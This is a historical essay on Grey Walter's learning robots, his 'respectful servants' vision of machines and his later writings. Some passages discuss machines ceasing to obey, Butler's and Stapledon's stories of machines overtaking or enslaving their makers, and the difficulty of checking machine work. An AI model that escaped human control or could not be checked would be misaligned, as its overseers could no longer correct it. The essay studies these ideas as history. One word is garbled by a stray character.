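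Of the passages that scholars quote from the chapter, this is the closest to the story of Frankenstein. The creatures behave badly, and their maker accepts the blame and proposes a repair, neither of which Victor Frankenstein did until it was too late. Walter was joking about the reflex, but he seems to have thought that a machine's bad behavior is a design fault that the designer can correct. By that reasoning, loss of control would be a temporary problem for a competent engineer.

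Walter may have overestimated how easy the repair was. To let another machine go first, a tortoise would have to recognise which machine deserved to, but it could not even tell another tortoise's lamp from a reflection of its own. Walter did work on a related problem. Boden reports that in about 1953 he built IRMA, the Innate Releasing Mechanism Analogue, named after the idea that animals are born with a tendency to respond in a specific way to a specific stimulus. He was especially interested in stimuli produced by another robot's actions, because they might allow several machines to coordinate. He showed IRMA to the Ratio Club in 1955, and it is the last device Boden credits him with building.

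### How CORA learned

Chapter 7 takes up the attributes that the tortoise lacked. CORA supplied several of them by learning that one signal predicts another. The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum explains that the circuit detected repeated coincidences between separate inputs. Walter divided the process into seven operations. From the way the machine behaved, one can work out roughly what the circuit had to do while the experimenter was pairing the whistle with the light:

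1. Because the whistle comes first, the circuit has to keep some trace of it until the light arrives.
2. If the light arrives while the trace lasts, the circuit registers a coincidence.
3. A single coincidence could easily be an accident, so the circuit adds them up. The machine's behaviour doesn't change until the total is large enough.
4. Once the total is large enough, the circuit connects the whistle to the approach response, and the machine sets off before any light appears.

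Setting off early is presumably what earned CORA the word "foresight". The machine acts on something that hasn't happened yet.

The adding up of coincidences explains the chapter's title. A single coincidence means nothing, but repeated coincidences are evidence of a connection. If a light follows a whistle by chance one time in ten, it will follow five whistles in a row only once in a hundred thousand times, so a machine that waits for five in a row will seldom mistake chance for a connection. The chapter's headings use betting terms for this, and one is about how the brain picks a double, which is a single bet on two results. Boden describes CORA as based on a probabilistic theory, which may have been partly influenced by Albert Uttley, another member of the Ratio Club.

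Walter also made a larger claim for the CORA circuit, which could respond to part of an association as if the whole were present. He considered this "essentially the same process" as recognising a pattern. The comparison has some merit, since a person can recognise a friend from a voice on the telephone. But CORA had only two signals to connect, each either present or absent. Recognising a face from different angles involves working out which signals belong together, and CORA's builders had already done that for it.

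A circuit that learns from coincidences can also learn something that later stops being true. Walter described an example in 1953 to a World Health Organization study group on child development. He had a moving model that had to find its way round a stool to reach its food. About a dozen times, he blew a police whistle and kicked the model, until it had learned that the whistle "meant trouble". When he then took the stool away and blew the whistle, the model made a detour round the place where the stool had been.

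The circuit was working correctly. The whistle had been a reliable sign of trouble, and the machine could not detect that the experimenter had changed the situation. This is a small, harmless example of what Wiener feared from machines that learn. Forgetting is a partial safeguard, because an association that fades eventually stops affecting what the machine does.

It is not entirely certain how often a learning tortoise ran about the floor. The Science Museum's record of the surviving device, *Conditioned Reflex Analogue, ‘CORA’, England, 1950-1953*, names W. J. "Bunny" Warren as the builder and dates it to about 1953. Boden says that Walter connected CORA to the circuitry of a mobile tortoise but never built it into one, and that it worked only as a static box on the bench. Yet Walter told the study group that he had worked with a moving model, and the journalist Chapman Pincher described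 a mobile "Cora" at the Paris conference of January 1951 that, after twenty lessons, moved when Walter whistled. It seems likely that a mobile version existed for a while and that the bench box is a separate, later device.

### The two-note whistle

Walter then tried to teach the machine two things at once. He used a British police whistle, which normally sounds two notes together, and closed one side or the other to blow a single note. He gave the machine two circuits, each tuned to one note. He sounded one note just before the machine touched an obstacle, so that it would learn to avoid things in response to that note. He sounded the other just before a light, which stood for food, so that it would learn to approach.

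When Walter sounded both notes together, the effect was "almost always disastrous", as he told the study group. The machine went off into the darkness and stayed there for five minutes "in a sort of sulk". It stopped responding to stimulation and ran round in circles. He wrote in *The Living Brain*, in the German version that Rettschlag quotes, that the model could learn and forget like an animal, and could even sulk and get annoyed like one when things became too much for it.

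Walter told the story differently in a paper that *Seminars in Psychiatry* printed in August 1972. In that version he blew only the note that meant food, and the machine dodged and dithered for minutes, which he put down to its poor ability to tell the two notes apart. In the earlier version, the machine detected both notes correctly and received contradictory instructions. Both could have happened on different occasions. The difference matters to an engineer because better tuning would fix only the fault in the later version.

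In 1972 Walter compared the breakdown to an anxiety conflict, in which a person is drawn to something and afraid of it at the same time. He had not intended to produce the breakdown, and he called it an emergent property, meaning that it came from the circuits acting together. The comparison has some merit, since Pavlov's laboratory had upset dogs in much the same way, by making a signal for food too hard to distinguish from a signal for no food. A model with two circuits shows that a conflict between learned responses can be enough to stop a system from working, even when no part has failed.

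But words like "sulk" make the resemblance seem closer than it was. An ordinary tortoise also drives in loops in the dark, because that is how it explores. The machine's failure to respond to signals for five minutes did need explaining, but an observer might equally well have called it a jam.

### Rest, shock and surgery

According to Walter, only three methods could relieve the condition. The first was rest, which meant leaving the machine alone in the dark until the effects wore off. On this occasion rest was enough, and the machine eventually found its way home. The second was shock, which meant switching the circuits off completely and starting again with a clean slate. The third was surgery, in which he cut out the circuit causing the trouble, and he called this the most satisfactory method for his purpose.

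All three had counterparts in the treatment of patients. Pickering (2008), in *Brains, Selves and Spirituality in the History of Cybernetics*, matches them with sleep therapy, electric shock and lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the front of the brain. He calls the psychiatry of the time brutal. Rettschlag notes that doctors at the Burden Institute, where Walter worked, used both electroconvulsive therapy and lobotomy.

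The remedies differ in how much they destroy. Rest removes the conflict by letting the learned associations fade. Switching off erases everything the machine has learned. Surgery removes some of its ability to learn. If Walter took out the whole learning circuit, the machine became reliable again because it was reduced to an ordinary tortoise that ignored whistles.

The comparison is a poor argument for operating on people. Walter knew which circuit held the association because he had built it. A surgeon had no diagram of the patient's brain and couldn't restore the connections he cut. Pickering sees a more refined version of Walter's idea about the cause of the illness in the work of the anthropologist Gregory Bateson. In Bateson's theory of the "double bind", the symptoms of schizophrenia are an unfortunate adaptation to a contradictory social situation, which shifts attention from a faulty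 circuit to the people around the patient.

### The penalties of intelligence

In chapter 7, the heading "The penalties of intelligence" directly follows "Breakdowns, human and mechanical". The order suggests that the breakdowns are the penalties, or at least the main ones. A plain tortoise can't learn, so it can't suffer from conflicting lessons. Once a machine can learn that one note means food and another means trouble, both responses can be active at once. On this reading, the penalties apply to anything intelligent, and Walter was thinking of people as much as machines.

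He said something similar to Pierre de Latil, a French science journalist who visited him in Bristol. Elsie was oversensitive that day and quickly ran down her batteries by rushing about in search of ideal conditions. Elmer had the opposite fault and spent days under the furniture. In de Latil's report, which Rettschlag quotes, Walter said that he would have to liven Elmer up and make him more intelligent, but that intelligence comes with a certain amount of irritability. He compared this with a radio that becomes unstable when it is tuned too finely. "Irritability" can mean bad temper or, in physiology, the capacity of living tissue to respond to a stimulus, and both meanings apply here because a machine that responds to more things can be disturbed in more ways.

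This general claim about machines could easily have become a warning. If cleverer machines break down in more complicated ways, letting them run anything important is risky. A tortoise that receives contradictory signals wastes five minutes in a dark corner, but an automatic train that did the same, or kept going at full speed without responding to its signals, might kill people.

Walter seems to have drawn a medical lesson instead. He gave his accounts of the two-note whistle to a study group on child development and to a psychiatric journal. He judged the remedies by their resemblance to treatments for patients and preferred surgery because it suited his purpose as an investigator. Wiener used breakdowns in the same way. Pincher reported from Paris that Wiener's light-seeking machine began to tremble uncontrollably when its "brain" was disturbed, and that Wiener compared this to the tremor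 of Parkinson's disease. The doctors at the conference expected machines like his and Walter's to give new insight into human brain troubles.

The alarm in that report came from the introduction printed with it in Australia's Sunday Herald on 28 January 1951. There, readers were told that the experts were beginning to fear they had made something more dangerous to the human race than any atom bomb. Pincher was satisfied that robots with superhuman mental powers would soon be possible, but he quoted nobody at the conference as being afraid of the machines. He described Walter using a torch and a whistle to show what Cora had learned.

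The breakdown of *Machina docilis* is therefore much better evidence of what Walter thought about neurosis than of what he feared from machines. It surprised him, but it doesn't count as a loss of control because he could fix it in three ways. All three depended on someone being able to leave the machine alone, switch it off or open it up, which was easy with a tortoise in a dark corner of the room.

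## The Living Brain on machines as servants of thought

The last chapter of *The Living Brain*, "The Brain Tomorrow", discusses people handing part of their thinking over to machines, but its main subject is the human brain. In the table of contents, Walter listed sixteen topics for the chapter, including the future of psychiatry, the Montessori method and "A new deal for genius". None names a machine, except possibly "The teacher's Black Box". In engineering, a black box is a device that one can study only by comparing what goes in with what comes out. Chapter 7 lists a "Black Box mystery" among its topics on how the brain learns, so the teacher's black box is most likely the pupil.

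These headings show the order of Walter's argument better than its substance, and several are ambiguous. His fullest statement of what he expected from machines is a short passage near the end that compares them to servants.

### Prediction, education and one-way mentality

After a summary of the book, Walter begins with "The duty of prediction". The word "duty" suits a public obligation better than it suits the predictions scientists make anyway to test their theories. Under that obligation, someone who can see where research is heading ought to tell the people it will affect, even at the risk of looking foolish. Walter had already done this in 1949, when he told the Bristol Rotarians about a forecasting brain.

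He then turns to education, under "Education and the mind" and "A case for mentality". He seems to have preferred "mentality", meaning a person's way of thinking, because a physiologist could hope to measure it, whereas "the mind" sounds like a thing inside the head. The book also uses "meaning" in a special sense. A heading in chapter 6 is "Meaning means association", and by that definition a whistle has a meaning for *Machina docilis* once the machine connects it with a light. That may be why "Meaning and causality" is a separate topic. The whistle doesn't cause the light, and people who learn by association can easily confuse meaning with cause.

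The topic "Three ways of thinking" in chapter 8 helps to explain what "one-way mentality" might be. In 1943 Walter and his colleagues at the Burden Institute sorted people by their alpha rhythm, a brain wave of about ten cycles a second that is usually strongest when someone sits relaxed with closed eyes. In the R group ("responsive"), the rhythm disappeared when people opened their eyes or concentrated. The M group ("minus") had hardly any alpha rhythm and tended to think in pictures. In the P group ("persistent"), the rhythm continued even with open eyes, and people tended to think in sounds or in the feel of movement. Another heading in the chapter, "Why Peggy and Michael quarrel", is presumably about a P and an M. Later researchers had trouble confirming that the alpha rhythm indicates how someone thinks, but the idea that people think in different ways doesn't depend on it.

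The "dangers of one-way mentality" are then probably the dangers of cultivating only one way of thinking. A school that teaches geometry entirely through diagrams, for example, would suit Michael but might convince Peggy that she is stupid. A reader who reviewed the book online in 2016 thought Walter's summary anticipated the theory of multiple intelligences, which fits this interpretation. Alternatively, "one-way" could describe communication, as when a teacher talks and never finds out what the class has understood. Walter, who had worked on feedback for years, would have disliked that. In both cases people do the harm, mostly to children, and no machine is involved.

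After the warning, Walter turns to "Greater aptitudes of the brain" and the Montessori method, in which young children choose their own tasks and use materials that reveal their mistakes without a teacher's help. In one exercise, a child fits ten wooden cylinders into ten holes of different sizes. A cylinder in the wrong hole leaves another that won't fit anywhere, so the child has to look again. This is an example of feedback, and it would likely have appealed to Walter, who used a water closet to explain cybernetics.

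### A new species without bigger heads

Walter next considers the "Chances of a new human species". Hayward, in *The Tortoise and the Love-Machine*, explains that Walter imagined linked changes in the nervous system, technology and society, and rejected the popular science fiction picture of descendants who have enormous domed heads or are nothing but brains. Evolution would happen indirectly, as new ways to store and communicate information relieved the brain of its routine operations and it then grew mentally through play and speculation.

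One reason to prefer this picture is that a century, or about four human generations, is far too short for natural selection to produce a new species but long enough for a society to acquire printing, schools or computers. The topic just before the new species is the "Unreason of 'inherited' or 'acquired'", and Walter evidently thought it foolish to make people choose between the two. Children inherit the ability to learn a language, for example, but acquire French or English from the people around them. If the acquired part can change quickly, people could come to live and think very differently with the brains they already have.

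The biologist Peter Medawar presented a version of the same idea in *The Future of Man* (1959), where he described a non-genetic system of heredity and evolution that depends on the activities of the brain. He complained that many biologists who wrote on the subject seemed to say little more than that people have brains and that having brains makes a great difference. Walter said more than this because he named the mechanism, the transfer of reasoning to machines.

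However, a new kind of human being produced by indirect evolution would depend a good deal on machines and schools. Children would inherit a larger brain without being taught, but if the advance comes from machines and schools, a child born in 2053 will have much the same brain as one born in 1953, and would lose most of the benefit if the machines stopped or the schools closed.

The next topic, "An atomized world", could have meant several things in 1953. It could refer to atomic bombs or atomic power. Since radiation causes mutations, it might also continue the discussion of a new species. Or it could mean a society broken up into isolated individuals or narrow specialists, which would lead into the following topic, "More delegation without specialization". Whichever Walter meant, the danger comes from people, who would drop the bombs or lose touch with one another.

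### Delegation without specialization

"Delegation" means giving a task to something else while keeping the benefit. Walter asks for more of it, so he must have thought some had already happened. For example, mammals keep their temperature steady through automatic adjustments, such as sweating and shivering, which leave the rest of the brain free for other things. Chapter 1 of *The Living Brain* ends with this subject, under the heading "Homeostasis, the inner calm". Pickering reports that Walter also explained nirvana in these terms, as the absence of thought when homeostasis is perfect.

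An animal that becomes very good at one task usually becomes specialized for it. A mole's forelimbs are shaped for digging, and it can't exchange them for something else at the surface. A man can dig well with a spade, then put it down and play the piano, because the spade is specialized for digging instead of his hands. On the most natural reading of the heading, Walter wanted to extend this to thinking, with machines specializing in particular kinds of reasoning so that people didn't have to. The heading would also cover human specialists, who learn more and more about one subject and may end up with a one-way mentality.

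The advantage lasts only as long as people can do without the tool. A man who has used a spade all his life can still scrape a hole with his hands if he must, but somebody who has always left long division to a machine cannot do it without one.

### The servants and the master brain

Walter predicts that the "exteriorization" of tedious or controversial reasoning, meaning its移 out of the head, will affect the brain and society as deeply as "skilled and respectful servants" affect a humble household (p. 194 of the 1953 edition, p. 234 of the Pelican). Besides relief from drudgery, he expects that once the servants have finished their work and quietly gone to their quarters, the "master brain" can find out where it belongs and "settle down to its proper work". The passage must come near the end of the main text, because only about twenty pages follow it in either edition, and these include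 three appendices, a bibliography and an index.

The "master brain" in this passage is the human brain, though a newspaper reader of 1953 might have taken it for a giant computer. The household is humble, so it has never had servants before and doesn't yet know what to do with its time. Walter plays on the old demand that servants should know their place by having the master discover his. The machines finish their work and withdraw, leaving him to do this without their help.

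Walter's own brain-wave analyser did the kind of tedious reasoning he meant, work that would otherwise have taken somebody hours with a ruler and a table of figures. Controversial reasoning is much harder to delegate, since people often disagree because they start from different assumptions or want different things. The philosopher Leibniz hoped in the seventeenth century that people would one day settle their disputes by calculation, and a machine could certainly do the calculating. It might have worked out correctly what devaluing the pound would do to the price of bread and to export orders, but not how many extra jobs in Coventry would make up for dearer bread in Bristol. A machine can settle such a question only if somebody has already put the answer in, perhaps without noticing.

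The servant imagery is odd for a man whose politics had passed through communism and anarchism. By 1953 few British families had live-in servants, but Walter's father, born around 1880, grew up when many middle-class homes did. If the father wrote the text, as his grandson Nicolas claimed in the notes that Boden quotes, the respectful servants may be his. The idea of delegation is much more likely to be Grey Walter's own. It has its own heading in the chapter, and in his 1963 *Anarchy* essay Walter described Wiener as hoping that machines would become "willing slaves" that made cultivated leisure possible.

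Walter doesn't sound worried that people might lose their dignity by leaving reasoning to machines. Turing had warned in 1951 that a machine that outthought people would humble them as a species. Pickering's account of the early cyberneticians may explain why Walter seems calmer. According to Pickering, they thought of the brain as another organ of the body, chiefly for acting in the world and adapting to it, and did not treat conscious reasoning as what makes human beings special. On that view, people could hand over their reasoning like any other chore without losing their dignity.

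### The argument and its premises

Walter offers an analogy rather than a proof, but one can set it out as an argument:

1. Machines will be able to do tedious and controversial reasoning well.
2. The machines will stay obedient.
3. People will be able to judge the machines' work.
4. Handing over this reasoning will leave people with time and mental energy to spare.
5. People who have this leisure will grow mentally.
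6. Therefore, handing over this reasoning will change the brain and society profoundly, and for the better.

The conclusion is reasonable if all five premises are true, but it is hard to test because Walter gives no date and doesn't say what evidence would show he was wrong. Machines were already doing some of the tedious reasoning by 1953, so he had good grounds for at least half of his claim about their skill. His claims about obedience, judgement and mental growth are more doubtful.

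### Whether the servants stay respectful

Walter gives no argument in the passage for expecting the machines to obey. He assumes it when he calls the servants "respectful". None of the chapter's sixteen headings suggests a discussion of the question.

He may have thought the point too obvious to need defending, because machines that depend on people to operate them wouldn't rebel. The machines that did reasoning in 1953 were calculators, which he had already called parasites on their human hosts. A heading in chapter 5, "Computors and organ-grinders", makes a similar joke, since a barrel organ plays only while someone turns the handle.

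But a barrel organ is a poor model of a respectful servant, who does more than carry out orders. If a master asks for something hot for a guest, a good servant knows to bring soup and not a poker from the fire. The machines in Wiener's warning about literal obedience lack this knowledge of what the master would want. Walter might have answered that machines could learn their owners' wishes. But a machine that learns can also break down, as *Machina docilis* did over the two-note whistle. Servants more like *Machina docilis* would understand more than those like barrel organs, but their good behaviour would be less certain.

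In 1863 Samuel Butler had rejected the idea that machines would remain servants. His letter to a New Zealand newspaper, titled "Darwin among the Machines", is excerpted in the University of Oxford's *Speculation regarding the future evolution of mind (c.1850-1940)*. Butler argued, at least half in jest, that people were creating their own successors. Every day they made machines more powerful and more delicate, and gave them a self-regulating power that would do for machines what intellect had done for humanity. He predicted that, over the ages, people would find themselves the inferior race.

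Butler and Walter both saw machines as part of human evolution, but they disagreed about who would benefit. Butler expected machines to improve until they overtook their makers, while Walter expected the makers to improve because they had machines. Much depends on which improves faster, and the servants passage gives no reason to think it will be the people. Walter had just built machines with the self-regulation that Butler thought important. But Butler's argument also has a gap, because a machine can regulate itself perfectly, as the ball-cock in a cistern does, without any drive towards supremacy.

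Jean Howard, who reviewed the book for The Spectator in 1954, found nothing alarming in Walter's machines. She called them wonderful toys, though she knew from his chapter on them that they could learn, become neurotic and break down. She thought that chapter was the most lucid and absorbing in the book, but she disliked the book's jokes and fanciful speculations and complained that Walter never stopped to explain "scanning".

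### Whether the master can judge their work

The master in Walter's passage waits for the servants to finish and leave, and doesn't inspect anything. Walter seems to assume that the work will be good, or that the master would notice if it weren't.

For some kinds of reasoning this is fair. It takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051, but if a machine produces 83 and 97, anyone can check them with one multiplication. But the master can't compare a five-year forecast with events until five years have passed, and by then he may have changed those events by acting on it. Controversial reasoning is probably the worst case, because much of the controversy comes from disagreement about how to check the answer.

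Checking also uses up the leisure the servants are supposed to provide. Suppose a household gives its machines 100 pieces of reasoning a week, each of which would take a person an hour to do and half an hour to check, and the machines get two of them wrong. If the master checks everything, he catches both mistakes and gains 50 hours. If he checks one piece in ten, chosen at random, he gains 95 hours but on average misses 1.8 of the two mistakes. A household that trusts its servants will be tempted to give up some certainty for more leisure.

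Walter's table of seven modes in chapter 5, though made for nerve cells, can help show whether the master or the machine is in charge. In the servants passage, Walter assumes that the master (A) drives the machine (B). But when a master acts on his machines' output, and his actions become their next input, each drives the other. To tell the two cases apart in a household, someone might have to send the servants away for a week and see whether the master can still run the place. If he can't, he has become dependent on them, even if they have obeyed every order.

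### Whether leisure makes minds grow

Walter did more to support the claim about mental growth, and most of the chapter bears on it. He discussed education, greater aptitudes and genius before making his forecast about machines, presumably because he thought that people had to learn how to use their freedom. A child who has spent years choosing tasks in a Montessori classroom is at least better prepared for a free afternoon than one who has always waited for instructions.

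Walter's view has some historical support. Servants and a private income allowed Charles Darwin to spend eight years studying barnacles. But many other gentlemen with the same advantages spent their time hunting foxes, so leisure alone doesn't explain why Darwin used his for science.

Another reader of Walter's book, writing online in 2021, recalled that it ends by comparing the effect of delegating menial brain work with the leap that followed agriculture. If the summary is accurate, the comparison both helps and hurts Walter's case. Farming eventually produced enough surplus food to support scribes and astronomers, which is roughly what he hoped machines would do for thought. But skeletons show that many early farmers were shorter and less healthy than the foragers before them. The surplus also supported kings, tax collectors and full-time soldiers, and it divided people into specialized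 trades, which was the outcome he wanted to avoid.

The "proper work" itself raises a further difficulty. According to Hayward, Walter meant the brain to grow by play and speculation. Chapter 10 gives reasoning to machines and leaves exploring to people, yet Walter had named his tortoise *Machina speculatrix*, and exploring was what it did best. He may have thought that a tortoise's exploring had little in common with a person's, and in 1953 that was surely true. But if a machine with two valves could explore crudely, better machines might take over some of the master's proper work too, and there would have to be another reason for people to remain the masters.

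### Which dangers he had in mind

The dangers Walter names in the headings of chapter 10 concern people. One-way mentality is a fault in how they think or teach, and an atomized world is something they would bring on themselves. He names no danger in the passage on machines as servants. People could lose control of these servants only if the servants stopped being respectful, and Walter wrote as if they wouldn't.

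Dependence is the danger that fits Walter's analogy best. Even if the servants are skilled, obedient and well-meaning, the master may forget how to cook. Walter would presumably have answered that the master has better things to do. People have accepted similar losses before. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, an Egyptian king objects that writing will make learners forgetful. He was partly right, since few people now memorise epics, but most readers would still rather have books. Relying on machines to think is different because people who have forgotten how to reason can't easily check the machines' work, whereas a reader can check one book against another.

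Misuse is missing from the passage for a different reason. Walter writes about one household with one master brain, as if humanity were a single family that owned its machines in common. Such a family has no outsiders to use the machines against, and none of its members lose their jobs to them, as the workers do in Wiener's warning about mechanical slaves. In the talk that the Grey River Argus reported in 1949, Walter had imagined separate nations and named misuse by one of them as the danger.

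## The novel Further Outlook and its future history, 1956

*The Living Brain* gives its household of master and servants no date and no neighbours. Walter's time-travel novel *Further Outlook*, published three years later, at least dates its future history, which runs to 2056. The following account of the story relies on two sentences by John Clute and David Langford in the SF Encyclopedia, not on the novel itself.

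Clute and Langford judge the book fundamentally optimistic and call its views of future history "illustrative", which suggests that Walter used the story mainly to show readers how a future society might work. They name no traveller, no stop on the way to 2056 and no machine except the time machine. Their short summary has to leave out nearly everything in the 224-page book, so we can't tell from it whether the novel has robots that obey, robots that break down, machines that govern, or no thinking machines at all.

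The history to 2056 in *Further Outlook* is fundamentally optimistic, but it could still include a revolt of the machines, as long as people survived it. H. G. Wells's future history *The Shape of Things to Come* (1933) ends in peace and plenty, but only after a long war and a plague that kills a large part of humanity.

### The snowflake curve

The Swedish mathematician Helge von Koch described the curve behind the American title, *The Curve of the Snowflake*, in 1904. Its construction starts with an equilateral triangle. The middle third of each side is replaced with two sides of a smaller equilateral triangle pointing outwards, which gives a six-pointed star with twelve short sides. The snowflake is the shape that the drawings approach as this step is repeated on every side without end.

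Each step replaces every side with four new ones, each a third as long, so the perimeter grows by a factor of 4/3. If the first triangle has sides of length 1, the perimeter after $n$ steps is

$$P_n = 3\left(\frac{4}{3}\right)^n$$

It starts at 3 and reaches about 53 after ten steps. After a hundred it is more than nine trillion, and it has no upper limit.

The area behaves differently. The first step adds three triangles, each a ninth the size of the original, so the area grows by a third. Each later step adds four times as many triangles as the step before, but each is only a ninth as large, so the step adds 4/9 as much area. Counting the original triangle as 1, the total is

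$$A = 1 + \frac{1}{3}\left(1 + \frac{4}{9} + \left(\frac{4}{9}\right)^2 + \cdots\right) = 1 + \frac{1/3}{1 - 4/9} = \frac{8}{5}$$

After ten steps the area is already 1.5998. The remaining steps add almost no area, but they make the curve infinitely long.

No real object could have such an edge. If the first triangle had sides of ten centimetres, the pieces would be about as wide as an atom after nineteen steps. The outline would still be finite, at about 71 metres, and the shape would fit on a sheet of paper.

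Koch wanted an example of a continuous curve that has no tangent anywhere, and his curve has corners at every scale. Mathematicians now call such shapes fractals, but as Clute and Langford point out, the word did not exist when Walter wrote his novel.

They call Walter's use of the curve ingenious without explaining what he did with it. It may have appealed to him because the snowflake gains endless detail while hardly getting any larger, which fits his view that rich connections matter more in a brain than size. But the curve may do something different in the plot, such as explaining how the time machine works.

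### Reviews and readers

Anthony Boucher, an American critic and crime novelist who edited *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction*, reviewed the American edition in its March 1957 issue. Author Wars' bibliographic listing *The Curve of the Snowflake* includes the review. The magazine's index, *Stories (by date)*, gives the title of Boucher's column that month as "Best Science-Fantasy Books of 1956", and the table of contents on FantLab, a Russian science fiction site, lists it at five pages.

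A note in Author Wars' *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction, March 1957* describes Boucher's column as a list of the year's best books, followed by reviews of a handful of titles. A novel could get a review without being on the list, so the column's title doesn't establish that Boucher thought Walter's novel one of the best of the year. None of these listings records whether he liked it.

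The review at least brought the book to the attention of regular science fiction readers, who were used to gloomier futures. In the same issue, the film critic Charles Beaumont covered the new film of George Orwell's *1984*, along with *It Conquered the World* and *The Mole People*.

Author Wars' *Further Outlook* records that the Science Fiction Book Club reissued the novel in hardback in Britain in 1957, at five shillings and sixpence. The club evidently expected its members to enjoy the book, but the reissue doesn't show how many did. Cooper's verdict that the novel was not very successful could refer to its sales or its quality. No British review has turned up, so it is unclear whether readers there found Walter's future attractive, alarming or dull.

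### Reading a novel as a forecast

It would be hard to tell what Walter expected even from a complete list of the machines in *Further Outlook*. If a robot in the book turned on its owners, for example, Walter might have feared this, or he might have included the scene because science fiction readers wanted one. Isaac Asimov, the American writer of robot stories, claimed in 1981 that "there is only one basic plot to the intelligent-machine story", according to a page from Aberystwyth University. In that plot, people create a machine to serve them and it ends up dominating them.

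If Asimov was right, loyal machines would be stronger evidence about whether Walter feared intelligent machines than rebellious ones would be. In a made-up example, four in five novelists who fear such machines include a revolt in a book about them, and three in five who don't fear them also include one to please their readers. Someone who started with a 50 per cent chance that Walter was afraid should then raise it to about 57 per cent on finding a revolt, or lower it to about 33 per cent on finding that the machines stayed loyal.

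Asimov was exaggerating, however, since the robots in his own *I, Robot* (1950) have built-in laws against harming people. The British anthologist Edmund Crispin also gave a different account of what usually goes wrong in science fiction, in an introduction that Pilgrim (1963) quotes at length in *Science fiction and anarchism*. Crispin agreed that the stories were "much engrossed with Doom", but he blamed the disasters on human arrogance and warmongering, or on people applying a new technique too hastily. On Crispin's account, readers expected a human culprit, so a machine that went wrong without one would be stronger evidence of Walter's private fears than it would be on Asimov's account.

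There are better reasons to take the novel's future seriously. Its British title comes from weather forecasts, which gave the "further outlook" after the forecast for the next day or so. Walter had also written in *The Living Brain* about a duty to predict. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction summarises an argument by the historians Frank and Fritzie Manuel that utopias changed from describing a better place, which readers could compare with their own society, to describing a better time. Utopias then became speculation about what might really happen. Walter's novel, with a history that runs from the 1950s to 2056, is of this later kind.

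But speculation about what might happen is weaker than a forecast. Olaf Stapledon explained the difference in the preface to his future history *Last and First Men* (1930), which Standard Ebooks reproduces. He had tried to invent a story that might seem possible, "or at least not wholly impossible", and he thought that controlled imagination of this sort was good exercise for people bewildered by the present. In one episode, a future human species creates enormous artificial brains, which later enslave and exterminate their makers. Stapledon was asking readers to consider this complete loss of control, not predicting it. Walter may have meant some of his own future in the same way. The date 2056 doesn't make his account more precise, since it is simply a hundred years after *Further Outlook* came out.

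An optimistic novel may also describe a future that its author wanted but did not expect. Pilgrim's essay appeared in *Anarchy* in December 1963, nine months after the magazine published Walter's essay on cybernetics. Pilgrim wanted anarchist ideas in popular fiction because novels reach many people who never read political essays, and people who have met an idea in light reading will find it less strange when a speaker argues for it. Nothing shows that Walter wrote *Further Outlook* for this purpose. If he did, its society of 2056 is rather poor evidence of what he expected, though it is good evidence of his politics.

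Pilgrim's account of Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano* (1952) shows how a novelist can warn readers about obedient machines. Managers and engineers have automated the economy and abolished war and hunger, but most people have lost their sense of being useful. They rise up and smash the machines, then start repairing the ones that will put them out of work again. The machines always obey, and the harm comes from people's dependence on them, which casts doubt on Walter's hope that people relieved of drudgery would find better things to do. A reader of *Further Outlook* could learn at least as much from how its characters spend their free time as from whether its robots obey.

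The novel's most useful passages would be those that match something Walter published as fact or argued in a talk. For instance, if the novel's people in 2056 leave tedious reasoning to machines, that would suggest he still held the expectation he set out in 1953.

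## Who is to control whom: his later writings, 1956 to 1970

In 1956, the year *Further Outlook* came out, Walter also lectured on "The Imitation of Mentality" at the Royal Institution, a London society known for its public science lectures. Boden lists the printed version, which takes up five pages of the society's *Proceedings*. Walter had called his first *Scientific American* article on the tortoises "An Imitation of Life", and in *The Living Brain* he seems to have used "mentality" to mean a person's way of thinking. The lecture's title therefore suggests that his ambitions had grown and that he was ready to discuss imitating thought as well as animal behaviour, though it is unclear from the title how far he expected the imitation to go.

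In 1961 Walter wrote a new preface for the Pelican edition of *The Living Brain*, which gave him a chance to revise what he had said about machines in 1953. He let the comparison of machines with respectful servants stand. Boden and Holland cite the 1953 text in their papers on the tortoises, so their accounts of his ideas do not draw on the preface.

His fullest account of machines from these years is his essay "The development and significance of cybernetics", in the March 1963 issue of *Anarchy*. Nicolas Walter's claim that Karl did the writing applies only to the two books, so the essay's wording is much more likely to be Grey Walter's own.

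### Any function that can be defined

Walter stated the basic axiom of cybernetics as "any function or effect that can be defined can be imitated". He added that cyberneticians applied this even to the highest human nervous functions. If they were right, no ability is beyond machines merely because it is human. Someone who thinks a machine could never be creative has to explain what creativity is, and an engineer would know what to build if the explanation were precise enough.

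His example was translation. If translating means replacing each English word with the corresponding Russian one, a computer with a dictionary can do it, and the result is "explicit and inevitable". But many words have several meanings and some have no equivalent, so the machine would print a string of alternatives in some places and nothing in others. A better definition of translation has to include probabilities, because what a message conveys depends on the messages before and after it and on what else the speaker might have said.

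The builder has learned something about language from the machine's failure, and Walter valued working models because people could learn from them in this way. He called them "crystallised hypotheses". In his view, a good model has no unnecessary parts and is simple enough for a scientist to see the problem clearly through it. It is also brittle, so its failure is obvious, whereas an explanation in words can be stretched to fit the results.

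The axiom is too strong as a general rule. A proof that Turing published in 1936 implies that no computer can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop, although the task is well defined. People can't do this either, so the result doesn't help anyone who wants to reserve thinking for humans. A more practical difficulty is that a definition may be useless as a method. Anyone who knows the rules can define perfect chess in a few lines, but a machine that played by checking every possible game would have to check more games than there are atoms in the observable universe.

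The axiom also has a consequence for control that Walter did not mention in the essay. If machines can imitate only what somebody can define, building respectful servants requires a definition of respect. The literal obedience that worried Wiener is fairly easy to define, but nobody has a definition of "do what I would really want" that an engineer could use. A machine might learn what its owner would really want without a definition, as CORA learned associations, but the owner would then have to find out what the machine had learned.

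### Dragons and tortoises

Walter was scathing about exaggerated reports of machines. He wrote that nobody could yet be a professional cybernetician, and that this gave the subject freshness, enthusiasm "and sometimes irresponsibility". In his account, a scientist sketches a machine that might be possible, and other people repeat the story until it becomes the legend of a real super-robot, just as sailors' tales established the sea serpent. As science fiction turned into reality, he saw a real danger of "myth-makers reporting dragons where there are only electronic tortoises". He advised readers of this literature to check whether the word "model" meant a piece of machinery or only an idea.

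Hayward, in *Papers (1917-1980) re the neuroscientific work of the Burden Neurological Institute*, lists a 1956 magazine article by the psychologist Frank George among the papers of Walter's institute. The article was about robots, including Walter's tortoises, and its heading included the prediction that "within ten years we could leave most of our work to machines". Seven years later, Walter nevertheless recommended one of George's books in the *Anarchy* essay.

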